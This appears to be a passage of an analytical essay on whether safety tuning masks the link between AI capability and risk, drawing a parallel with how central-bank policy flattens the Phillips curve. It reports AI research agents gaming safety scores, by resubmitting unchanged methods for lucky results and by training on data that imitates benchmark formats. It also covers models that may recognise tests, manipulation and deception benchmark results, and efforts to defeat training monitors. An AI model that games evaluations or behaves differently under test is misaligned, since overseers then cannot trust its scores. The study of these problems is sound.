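The result depends on how common very large errors are. If they are much more common than very large differences in true safety, an extreme score probably reflects an extreme error. For instance, a model that passes every one of 10,000 test requests may be more likely to have seen the requests in training than to be flawless. In that case, if the error is independent of the goal, further tuning stops improving the goal, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the weak form. In the strong form, further tuning drives the goal to its lowest value. In their example of the strong form, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

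Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can fully specify what developers want or knows how the errors are distributed, so nobody can predict the point at which tuning becomes harmful. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise such systems.

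Their claim about the default is open to dispute. The mathematical results describe tuning that increases without limit, but developers stop at some point, and tuning that would eventually do harm may do good before then. Developers also don't need to know the turning point in advance if they can recognise it when they reach it. Yang and colleagues found it at about step 240 by checking against a judge that wasn't used in training.

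Tuning is most likely to reduce real risk when the test covers the harms that matter, the developer changes a cause of those harms and not just the score, and the tuning stops before further gains come mostly from the metric's errors. In safety work, the last condition is the hardest to check because serious harm may be rare or may appear only after release, and a stronger test can miss the same harms as the one the developer tuned to, especially if the model recognises both as tests.

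## What is known about correlations and tuning in AI models

In principle, control, selection and a weakened metric can each make a correlation between capability and safety misleading. Finding out which of them affect real models requires both the correlations and some knowledge of how developers responded to the scores. Researchers have published a good deal about the correlations but less about developers' responses.

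### Correlations before and after chat training

Ren and colleagues published their correlations in 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Their results are still useful because they cover both base models, which have only learned to continue text, and chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and usually to refuse dangerous ones. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, from the same eight developers and mostly from the same model families.

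Ren and colleagues calculated their capability score separately for base and chat models, using twelve benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 between this score and a safety benchmark as low. As a reference point for a high correlation, they cited the 0.815 correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests that measure much the same thing. They counted around half of the safety benchmarks as closely tied to capability.

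Ren and colleagues' results for BBQ, a test of social bias, differ sharply between the test's two halves. In the Disambiguated half, the text contains the answer to a question about two people. In the Ambiguous half, it doesn't, and an unbiased model should say that it can't tell. Among chat models, the correlation with capability was 76.8% for the Disambiguated half and −37.3% for the Ambiguous half. The Disambiguated questions mostly test reading comprehension, but they complain that Google DeepMind and others have reported the results as evidence of safety. The Disambiguated score was a poor measure of risk even before any tuning.

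The next table compares base and chat models. A positive correlation means more capable models scored as safer. HarmBench is a collection of 410 harmful requests. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and more knowledge counts as less safe. The sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the answer a user seems to prefer.

| Safety benchmark | Base models | Chat models | Implied share of capability's effect offset |
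|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | −0.655 | −0.182 | 79% |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | −0.792 | −0.314 | 75% |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by an AI model | −0.787 | −0.428 | 63% |
| WMDP | −0.906 | −0.886 | 11% |
| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 | About 0% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | 0.308 | −0.373 | Not applicable |
| BBQ Disambiguated | 0.836 | 0.768 | Not applicable |

The last column is a rough calculation that does not come from Ren and colleagues. It assumes that capability's effect in base models is its effect without mitigation, and that everything else varies equally among base and chat models. For a correlation of size ρ, capability's contribution relative to everything else is ρ/√(1 − ρ²). For plain harmful requests, this ratio is 0.867 among base models and 0.185 among chat models, so about 21% of capability's effect remains in chat models.

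Control would produce this pattern, because chat training usually teaches models to refuse harmful requests but doesn't usually remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. The correlation for harmful requests shrank by more than half in most of these comparisons, while the correlation for WMDP barely moved. The base models' results also make it hard to argue that capability has no effect on these tests. Selection doesn't explain the difference well, since companies often released a base model and its chat version together.

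The correlation may also have weakened because some developers trained their models to refuse far more than others did, for reasons unrelated to capability. This would have added variation to the scores without changing the slope, so comparing slopes would help distinguish this explanation from control. To account for the drop on plain requests by itself, the added variation would have had to make the scores about 3.6 times as spread out.

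Another possibility is that small base models passed HarmBench because they could not write a coherent answer to a dangerous request. Chat training teaches even small models to answer what a user asks, which would weaken the correlation without any safety work. Sampling error also matters, because with 26 models, treated as independent, a correlation of −0.182 is compatible with true values from about −0.53 to +0.22. Even if the base-model correlation is exact, the share of it that was offset could be from about 30% to more than 100%. The models are also not independent, because eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

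Some of the other results don't fit the idea that chat training simply offsets capability. On BBQ Ambiguous, greater capability went with better scores among base models and worse scores among chat models. On a test that counts ethical violations in text adventure games, the correlation with capability fell from 0.083 in base models to −0.529 in chat models, so chat training seems to have created a problem that grew with capability. On a test of whether models assist with cyberattacks, the correlation rose from −0.196 to 0.404. Chat training may have overcorrected there, although both figures are imprecise.

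Ren and colleagues advise researchers to design safety benchmarks that do not correlate with capability, since a developer cannot do well on such a benchmark merely by making a bigger model. This advice is hard to apply to jailbreak tests, which appear to meet the standard among chat models but correlate closely with capability among base models. A low correlation may therefore result from the developers' training instead of the benchmark's design. Ren and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they also advise rechecking the correlations as new techniques such as refusal training come into use.

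Wang and colleagues and *PropensityBench* found correlations of about 0.1 in newer models, no larger than those for plain harmful requests in 2024. The newer results don't replicate the 2024 ones, because the tests and capability scores were different.

### Newer models and a wider range of risks

In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 14 chat models released between May 2024 and December 2025. DeepSight is a set of tools from the Shanghai AI Laboratory for testing models and examining their internal workings. One part of the study covers ordinary harmful content, and the other consists of nine tests of what they call frontier risks, such as deception, manipulation and deliberately hiding an ability.

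On harmful content, they report that safety has a "significant positive correlation" with the models' underlying cognitive ability, but their ranking suggests that the relationship is weak at best. The Qwen3 and Claude models are in the top group, GPT-4o and the Llama-3 models in the second, and the Kimi and Gemini Flash models in the bottom group. Yet Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash are newer than GPT-4o and outperform it on most capability tests. If there is a positive correlation, it could mean that capable models understand better which requests are harmful, or that the companies with the strongest models also do the most safety training. Selection could also contribute, because the sample includes only models that their developers chose to release, 14 in all.

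Results on the frontier tests were more mixed, and no model came first on more than two of them. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall average, 74.9%, but tied for the worst score on manipulation, at 1.1%. A single correlation between capability and "safety" would hide differences of this size.

On two of the tests, the average scores were 95.0% and 96.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current training deals with these risks effectively. The scores could also be high because the tests are too easy or because some models recognise them as tests. Whichever explanation is right, a correlation between these scores and capability would provide little information, because the scores hardly vary.

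On manipulation, however, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had an average safety rate of 11.6%, compared with around 30% for the others. Safety rates were stable until early 2025, then fell to between 1% and 5% for many new models, and partly recovered in December 2025 with GPT-5.2 (23.3%) and Gemini-3-Flash (27.8%). Zhang and colleagues think reasoning lets models construct better deceptions. They suggest that leading companies may have added new safeguards in time for the December models.

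If both suggestions are right, capability had a harmful effect that was visible for most of a year before developers began to offset it. The data can't establish this, because the reasoning models are also newer, and other parts of their training changed at the same time. The recovery may also be more complete than it looks. All the manipulation scores are multiples of one ninetieth, so the test probably has 90 cases, and a score near 30% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The two December models are therefore hard to distinguish from the 2024 models, which scored about 33%. The fall to 1% or 2% is much too large to be sampling error.

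In Ren and colleagues' study, more capable chat models nearly always had worse WMDP scores. *DeepSight* reports a different pattern. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best score (93.2%), and GPT-5.2 (74.4%) did better than the much smaller InternLM3-8B (56.8%). If these scores are the percentage of questions that a model failed to answer correctly, Kimi-K2-Thinking got only 6.8% right, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. A strong model is unlikely to know so little. It may have refused to answer, or the scoring program may have been unable to read its answers. If it refused, the metric now partly measures mitigation instead of knowledge.

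Zhang and colleagues also found that smaller models were less honest. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, open models with up to 30 billion parameters scored 40% on average, while larger ones scored 47%. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and honesty. But the comparison covers only nine models, and without Kimi-K2-Thinking the gap shrinks from 6.8 points to 2.7. If the gap is real, it could come from differences in capability or from developers doing less safety training on their cheaper models.

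### Which metrics developers tune to

The masking argument assumes that developers tune models to the same metrics that observers correlate with capability. In risk management terms, they are supposed to do this. Ziosi and colleagues define mitigation as "risk reduction until acceptability is reached", which is the same rule a thermostat follows.

The companies' policies follow this rule only loosely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety frameworks of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a good framework pairs each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the risk measure passes a threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own threshold, or the company pauses development or deployment. The developer should also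 state how much risk it will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity of harm.

Stelling and colleagues graded AI companies' written commitments on managing risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% on stating its tolerance for risk. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and most kept discretion over important decisions with phrases like "may consider". The grades don't measure practice, so a company with a vague framework might still manage risk strictly, but an outsider could not use the framework to predict how much mitigation a more capable model would receive.

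The frameworks focus on a few categories of risk, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Evidence that developers respond to risk in those categories doesn't show that they also respond to scores for social bias or sycophancy. They may respond to only some of the tests in an observer's collection.

The reports companies publish with new models provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described problems in some areas of child safety. Anthropic had largely dealt with them by changing the instructions its chat service gives the model, and was working on them in the training of future models, so the episode includes both mitigation before release and tuning across generations. OpenAI's training against covert actions, described earlier, is another case of a company changing models to reduce a behaviour it also measures.

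It is harder to tell whether developers tune to the exact benchmarks that outsiders use. A company may report its BBQ score without having changed anything in response, or train its models on thousands of requests similar to HarmBench's without ever running HarmBench. Whether the tuning targets the exact benchmark matters for Goodhart effects, which depend on how closely the training resembles the test. It matters less for masking, because mitigation that lowers the risk itself will flatten the plot on any test that tracks the risk.

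Developers are aware of the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced that April, includes a section on "Risks of contamination or 'Goodharting'" in its account of how the company monitored training. Including this section suggests that Anthropic thinks its training could make its evidence of safety less trustworthy, even if it concludes that this didn't happen.

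### How far tuning can move the scores

The second premise is that tuning is strong enough to offset much of capability's effect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI agents could improve safety scores in a few days. The study covers ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. It comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which is a stronger claim.

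For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

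The agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

so a model that went from 60% to 90% had closed three quarters of the gap. They combined the benchmarks by multiplying these fractions and taking the appropriate root. A method that failed to improve any one benchmark therefore scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

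For each problem, Chen and colleagues also held back one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used the same benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so these were no longer a neutral test of the chosen methods. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison on Petri, and the same was true when the researchers applied them to larger models.

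This is good evidence that tuning to benchmarks can reduce the behaviour they are meant to measure. Scores on Petri also kept improving as scores on the target benchmarks improved, unlike in the experiments where quality peaked and then declined. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A company that tunes to a single well-known benchmark could therefore weaken that benchmark's link to risk, while tuning to several different benchmarks could improve the scores and also reduce the risk.

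Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But in a series of test runs on sycophancy, the agents closed between 17% and 29%. The comparison with people is uneven because the human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best attempt inflates the agents' figure.

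Closing a fixed share of the gap would flatten an observer's plot even if the developer treated every model the same, with no special attention to the most capable ones. Suppose the method closes 85% of the gap for both invented models, whose risks were 20 and 40 before mitigation. Their risks fall to 3 and 6, and the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.075. If all other differences between models shrank in the same proportion, the correlation would stay the same. But the random error in the test scores would not shrink as much, so the correlation would be harder to detect.

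The experiments were research demonstrations, not preparations for a release, and their main results came from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a further experiment closer to commercial practice, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

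In this experiment, Chen and colleagues reported the same metric that the agent optimised, the Petri score. The result shows that an agent can quickly bring a strong model close to the released version on one metric. It doesn't show whether the two models would be equally safe on a test not used in the tuning, and the best of more than 50 results probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

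The agents sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving the model. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In another 10, agents built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. The first tactic is a small version of picking the best of many noisy scores, and the second of tuning to the test instead of the behaviour, both discussed in the previous sections. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a resubmission that scored well by chance. Chen and colleagues had forbidden such methods and were looking for them, so the rate could be higher elsewhere.

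*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a similar system, which uses an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to one type of jailbreak. The paper reports the agent's success on safety evaluations for those problems. If such tools spread, developers will be able to respond to a bad score within days, and fewer released models will show how capability affects the score before developers tune to improve it.

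### A better-aligned model that poses more risk

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, meaning that it came closest to behaving as the company intended. Anthropic also thought that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, which seems to conflict with the first claim. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, an article about the system card, quotes its overall assessment that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

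Anthropic explained the apparent conflict by comparing the model to a mountain guide. Clients hire a more skilled guide for more dangerous climbs, so they may face more danger with that guide than with a less skilled one on an easy path. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder tasks and more freedom, and it can cause more damage when it does something wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows that a newer model can fail less often than an older one and still pose more risk. Suppose the older model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks, and each incident causes one unit of harm. The newer model does so in one of every 4,000 tasks, but it works with more access and less supervision, so each incident causes 10 units. Over 4,000 tasks, the older model causes 4 units of harm and the newer one causes 10, so the newer model's risk is two and a half times as high even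 though its failure rate is a quarter of the older model's.

If failure rates were plotted against capability, safety would appear to improve. The scores could be perfectly accurate, but they measure only how often a model misbehaves, which is one factor in the expected harm. This can happen without selection or gaming. Control may well have contributed, since Anthropic trains its models to behave better, but it reduced the frequency of misbehaviour by a smaller factor than the potential damage grew. To hold risk steady in the example, the company would have had to cut the newer model's failure rate to one in 10,000.

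The case is a clear example of how a correlation with a safety metric and a correlation with risk can have opposite signs. However, Anthropic measured only the model's behaviour in tests, and its statement about risk is a judgment that relies on the argument about capability. The low failure rates cannot refute that argument, and the case is not independent proof of it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on the two claims to urge policymakers to consider both what a malicious user might ask a capable model to do and what the model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. A failure rate measured on simple conversations would not show how the model behaves under those conditions.

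The claim that the model was well aligned also depends on whether the tests can find serious problems. According to Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, Anthropic argued that it would probably have detected a model that was consistently pursuing goals of its own. If that argument is wrong, the good scores may be weaker evidence about risk than they appear. Three days after publishing its risk update, Anthropic revised it to clarify that its attempts to defeat the monitoring of the model's training had covered one key component, not the full system.

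Claude Mythos 5 came two months later. In behavioural tests, Anthropic found it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Recent Claude models could score better because they are more capable, because they had more safety training, because of how Anthropic chose which versions to release, or because training improved their behaviour in tests more than in use. Mythos 5's slightly worse results than Mythos Preview's could have any of the same causes, or the difference could be noise.

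## How economists tested for masking in the Phillips curve

A flat Phillips curve in national data could mean that the central bank's policy is masking a real effect, or that the effect is small. To find out which, economists have looked for times and places where the central bank did not respond to the economy, responded badly, or moved interest rates by accident. If masking is the explanation, the curve should be steeper there.

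Most of these tests use US unemployment instead of the output gap. The unemployment gap is actual unemployment minus the natural rate, an estimate of the unemployment rate at which inflation would be stable. Because unemployment rises when output falls, a working Phillips curve slopes downward when it is drawn with unemployment. A slope of −0.5, for example, means that an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point.

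### Comparing policy periods

The simplest test is to compare periods of good and bad policy. McLeay and Tenreyro divided US data from 1957 to 2018 by who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They used core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, and shifted each chair's dates by six quarters because interest rates take time to affect the economy.

| Chair | Period | Slope |
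|---|---|---|
| Martin | 1957–1971 | −0.94 |
| Burns and Miller | 1971–1980 | 0.21 |
| Volcker, first part | 1981–1983 | −2.27 |
| Volcker, second part | 1984–1988 | 0.01 |
| Greenspan | 1989–2007 | 0.15 |
| Bernanke and Yellen | 2007–2018 | −0.13 |

Much of this fits the masking argument. In Martin's later years, loose policy let unemployment fall well below today's estimates of the natural rate, and inflation rose. Volcker's sharp interest rate increases, meant to end inflation, later pushed unemployment up and inflation down. Once policy was steadily stabilising inflation, the curve nearly disappeared.

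A missing Phillips curve does not prove that policy was good. In the 1970s the slope was positive, though few economists admire that decade's policy. Oil shocks raised inflation and unemployment together, and the Federal Reserve did too little to contain the inflation.

Comparing periods works only if nothing else that matters changed between them. The steepest slope in the table comes from twelve quarters in which people's expectations of future inflation were also changing. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* that this change caused most of the fall in inflation. When Volcker let unemployment rise and kept his job, people began to believe that he would bring inflation down for good. Firms that expect lower inflation raise their prices less, whatever the state of the economy. Unemployment was rising at the same time, so a regression attributes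 the effect of changing expectations to unemployment.

Unemployment rose by about five points between 1979 and 1982. If the Phillips curve had a slope of −2.27, that rise would have lowered inflation by eleven points, but core inflation fell by only about six, from 10% in 1981 to 4% in 1986. Forecasts of long-run inflation fell by about four points over the same years. Hazell and colleagues calculate from their own estimates that the rise in unemployment lowered inflation by only about two points. Bad policy may have made the Phillips curve visible in these years, but the change of policy also made it look much steeper than it was.

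### Controlling for supply shocks

Another approach is to control for the cost shocks that cause the simultaneity bias. If an economist could measure all of them and include them in the regression, the remaining changes in unemployment would come from demand and would reveal the curve.

Using core inflation does a little of this by removing the direct effect of food and energy prices. The economist Robert Gordon went much further with his "triangle model", which includes food and energy prices, import prices, changes in productivity growth, and the start and end of the 1970s price controls. According to McLeay and Tenreyro, he estimated a slope of −0.50 for 1962–1996, but only −0.31 when he extended the data to 2013.

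The curve may actually have flattened, or Gordon's controls may have become less complete. Oil was an obvious cost shock in the 1970s, but later shocks were harder to identify. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, for instance, some firms may have raised prices because borrowing had become expensive. A regression that controlled for oil and food prices would miss this. Its estimated slope would be too flat because these price increases would have kept inflation from falling much despite high unemployment.

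If the central bank cancelled every demand shock, controlling for the cost shocks would leave no variation in output to study, even if the economist had a complete list of them. The method therefore depends on the bank making mistakes in offsetting demand shocks, as well as on the economist knowing all the cost shocks.

Inflation expectations also make the Phillips curve hard to estimate, because they are part of the curve but can't be observed directly. McLeay and Tenreyro estimated several common versions of the curve on national data since 1990. The slope was −0.20 with no controls, −0.17 when they included professional forecasts of long-run inflation, and −0.01 when they used past inflation as a proxy for expectations. The estimated effect can therefore be modest or almost zero, depending on the control.

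### Monetary policy surprises as instruments

Instead of removing the bad variation, an economist can look for some good variation and ignore the rest. This requires an instrument, meaning a source of variation that moves the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way. (Peston, in his work on government spending, used the same word for a policy lever.)

One way to estimate the slope of the Phillips curve is to use unexpected changes in interest rates. Suppose the Federal Reserve raises rates by more than the state of the economy would explain, perhaps because it misread the data. If unemployment then rises by 0.5 points and inflation falls by 0.1 points as a result, the slope is −0.1/0.5, or −0.2. The Fed's usual response to oil prices doesn't distort this estimate, because the calculation uses only the effects of rate changes that the state of the economy doesn't explain.

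The main task is finding such surprises. Christina and David Romer built a well-known series from the Federal Reserve's records by keeping the part of each intended interest rate change that the Fed's forecasts did not explain. Other economists measure how much financial markets move in a short window around a Fed announcement, when little else is likely to have happened.

Regis Barnichon and Geert Mesters used the Romers' series as an instrument. McLeay and Tenreyro report that this produced a much steeper Phillips curve than an ordinary regression does, as masking predicts. For the years after 1990, Barnichon and Mesters used market surprises and found a flatter curve than in the earlier period. This could mean that the curve had weakened, but the surprises in those later years also carried much less information.

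The standard deviation of the Romers' surprises was 2.5 times larger before 1990 than it has been since. An instrument that hardly moves the supposed cause is called a weak instrument, and it creates two problems, the first of which is imprecision. The variance has fallen by a factor of 6.25 (2.5²), so, all else equal, an economist would need 125 years of recent data to match the precision of 20 years of older data.

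The second problem is that small flaws in the instrument matter more when surprises are smaller, and more data would not solve it. In the invented example, a typical surprise raises unemployment by 0.5 points and lowers inflation by 0.1. If the bank acted partly because it foresaw a price rise that the economist doesn't know about, and that rise adds 0.05 points to inflation, then inflation falls by only 0.05 points and the estimated slope is −0.1 instead of −0.2. If surprises become 2.5 times smaller but the flaw still adds 0.05 points, unemployment rises by 0.2 points and inflation changes by −0.04 + 0.05, or +0.01. The estimated slope is then +0.05, which has the wrong sign.

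When a central bank makes fewer unexplained policy moves, economists have less evidence about how its economy works. McLeay and Tenreyro expect estimating the Phillips curve from national data to become "ever more difficult" because policy in countries like the United States is now largely systematic.

Many studies instead use past values of inflation or output as instruments, on the assumption that last year's economy cannot depend on this year's cost shock. But cost shocks often last. If oil has been expensive since last year, last year's output already reflects the bank's response to it, so the instrument is still related to the shock. Values from several years ago avoid this problem, but they predict today's output poorly.

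Changes in government spending affect demand directly, so they look more promising, but they may barely move output because a good central bank offsets them. Some also affect inflation by changing what the economy can produce.

### Why cities help

The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it does not try to offset booms and slumps in individual cities. If a large factory closes in Detroit, for example, the Fed will not cut rates just to help Detroit, so local unemployment rises and stays up for a while.

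Nakamura (2022), an economist who worked with Hazell, gives the example of a recession that hits Texas but not Illinois. Economists can then measure how much inflation falls in Texas relative to Illinois. Anything that affects both states equally, such as a change in interest rates, does not change the comparison.

To make this comparison across many places and years, economists use fixed effects, which are separate constants for each area and each year. The area fixed effects remove whatever stays the same in an area over time, such as a natural rate that is always high. The year fixed effects remove whatever is common to all areas in a given year, including national policy and the national effect of oil prices.

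An invented example with two cities shows why both are needed. The true slope is −0.5. City B always has two points more unemployment than City A at the same rate of inflation. In the second year, an oil shock adds 1.5 points to inflation in both cities, and the central bank responds by raising unemployment by one point in both. A factory also closes in City B, raising unemployment there by another two points.

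| | Unemployment, year 1 | Inflation, year 1 | Unemployment, year 2 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| City B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

In City A, inflation and unemployment rose together, as they do at the national level after an oil shock. But unemployment rose two points more in City B than in City A, and inflation rose one point less. Dividing the difference in inflation (−1) by the difference in unemployment (2) gives −0.5, the true slope. With two cities and two years, a regression with city and year fixed effects does this same calculation.

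McLeay and Tenreyro ran the same kind of regression on 28 US metropolitan areas, which together contain more than a third of the country's population. They had 1,525 half-yearly observations from 1990 to 2017. Besides unemployment, each regression included the previous half-year's inflation, seasonal effects and a survey measure of expected inflation.

| Fixed effects included | Slope in the invented example | Slope in 28 US metropolitan areas |
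|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | −0.150 |
| Area only | +0.10 | −0.162 |
| Year only | −0.20 | −0.272 |
| Area and year | −0.50 | −0.379 |

The slope is about two and a half times as steep with area and year fixed effects as in the pooled regression, which has neither. The standard errors are 0.016 for the pooled slope and 0.052 for the steeper one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding only area effects makes almost no difference, while adding only year effects nearly doubles the slope. This pattern is what we would expect from masking, because the year effects remove the central bank's response to national shocks.

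The contrast is a little smaller when past inflation is taken into account. In the pooled regression, 36% of a change in inflation carries over to the next half-year, compared with 11% in the regression with both sets of effects. If unemployment rose by a point and stayed there, with expectations unchanged, inflation would eventually fall by about 0.24 points in the pooled regression and 0.42 points in the other, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2.5.

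Besides monetary policy, year effects also absorb national changes in the natural rate and in expectations, either of which could have flattened the pooled slope even if policy had played no part. The regional results therefore show that national data hide part of the relationship, but not how much of it is hidden because of policy.

The method has other weaknesses. It assumes that areas with rising unemployment are not having unusual cost shocks of their own, as a city might after a hurricane. An area fixed effect cannot remove a local natural rate of unemployment that changes over time. If a city's workers lose the skills its employers need, unemployment may rise for years without pushing inflation down. And if all areas moved together, removing the year effects would leave no variation to study.

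### From a city's slope to a country's

Even a perfect estimate of the slope for cities may differ from the slope of the national curve. Hazell and colleagues identify two reasons, which work in opposite directions.

One problem with comparing regions is that many goods have a national price. A phone costs about the same in a depressed city as in a booming one, so its price barely responds to local unemployment, even if it responds strongly to national unemployment. Including such goods makes the regional slope too flat. Hazell and colleagues therefore built new price indexes for US states from individual prices that government staff had collected since 1978, and studied only goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant meals.

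The other reason is that slumps last. Firms change their prices only now and then, so they look ahead, and if they expect high unemployment to continue they hold prices down now. A regression of inflation on current unemployment picks up the effect of the whole expected slump. In the model of Hazell and colleagues, the resulting slope has the size

κ/(1 − βρ)

where κ is the effect of one quarter's unemployment with expected inflation held fixed, β is the weight on the next quarter (0.99 in their work), and ρ is now the share of a rise in unemployment that remains after a quarter. If 90% remains, the measured slope is about 9 times κ. If 95% remains, it is about 17 times κ.

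Some of the excitement about steep regional curves may therefore come from comparing different quantities. McLeay and Tenreyro did control for expected inflation, but the survey they used covers only four broad regions, and Hazell and colleagues suspect that it misses most of the differences between cities. The comparison among the 28 areas is less affected by this problem because all four regressions use the same data and survey. It would still mislead if local slumps typically lasted longer than national ones.

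Hazell and colleagues also looked for masking in their own data. The next table shows the effect of an extra percentage point of unemployment on annual inflation in local goods and services. The signs are reversed from the original, so a negative number again means higher unemployment lowers inflation.

| Fixed effects included | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| State only | −0.449 | −0.009 |
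| State and time | −0.198 | −0.090 |

The curve seems to have almost vanished after 1990 when the estimates leave out time effects, but with time effects it was never very steep and flattened by about half. Adding time effects makes the curve flatter before 1990, which fits the idea that falling expectations had made it look steeper than it was. It makes the curve steeper after 1990, as we would expect if the central bank's policy was masking it.

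The second change is weaker evidence than McLeay and Tenreyro's. The post-1990 slope of −0.090 has a standard error of 0.057, so the true slope could easily be zero. The flattening isn't statistically significant either, so the data fit both an unchanged curve and a much weaker one.

As a further check, Hazell and colleagues used an instrument, predicting each state's boom from its mix of industries and the growth of those industries in the rest of the country. For example, when world demand for oil rises, Texas booms and its residents eat out more, but the cost of running a restaurant there changes only through local wages and national prices. With this instrument, the slopes were −0.422 before 1990 and −0.332 after. These estimates are steeper than the first set mainly because these booms last longer. The two sets are almost the same when converted to κ.

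In the version published in 2022, Hazell and colleagues' main conclusion was still that the slope of the Phillips curve is small, was already small in the early 1980s, and has declined only modestly since. They attribute the stability of inflation since the 1990s mostly to firm expectations about long-run inflation. Those expectations partly reflect good policy, since a central bank has to earn people's trust. But this explanation differs from masking, which could happen even if expectations never changed.

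### Better policy or a weaker curve

In *What's Up with the Phillips Curve?* (2020), Del Negro, Lenza and colleagues tried to distinguish masking from a real weakening of the curve. They noticed that the two explanations imply the same behavior for inflation but opposite behavior for the rest of the economy.

Their argument needs only two equations. Leaving out cost shocks, the Phillips curve is π = κx, where π is inflation and x is the output gap, so κ is positive again. The central bank's behaviour is

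x = d − π/φ

where d is a demand shock, such as a collapse in lending, and φ (phi) measures how much inflation the bank tolerates. For each unit of inflation, it removes 1/φ units of output, so a small φ means a strong response. Solving the two equations gives

x = φd/(φ + κ)

π = φκd/(φ + κ)

The following numbers are invented and show what happens after a demand shock of one unit.

| | κ | φ | Change in output | Change in inflation |
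|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The curve weakens | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Policy responds more strongly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Inflation moves equally little in the last two rows, so inflation data alone can't distinguish them, but output moves ten times as much if the curve has weakened. Economists can therefore tell the explanations apart by looking at how a demand shock affects real activity. If output and unemployment still move but inflation doesn't, the relationship has weakened. If none of them move, the central bank is probably offsetting the shock, and the curve may be as steep as ever.

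To find demand shocks, Del Negro and colleagues used the excess bond premium, the part of companies' borrowing costs that their risk of default does not explain. When it jumps, credit is scarce, and firms cut investment and jobs. Unlike the Romers' policy surprises, these shocks have become larger, with a standard deviation about 60% higher after 1990 than before, mostly because of the financial crisis. The researchers then compared the effects of a one-point jump in the premium during 1973–1989 and during 1989–2019.

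In the earlier period, inflation fell significantly after such a jump, but in the later period it barely reacted, even though unemployment still rose. Unemployment rose less than before in the first few quarters, which suggests that policy had become better at limiting the initial effect. But it stayed high for longer, and the total effect on unemployment over five years was larger than in the earlier period.

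This is hard to explain by masking alone. Del Negro and colleagues conclude that the Phillips curve has become much flatter, though not completely flat, and that better policy played a smaller part. Similarly, a large forecasting model from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could broadly reproduce the change in the data if only the curve's slope changed after 1990, but not if only monetary policy did.

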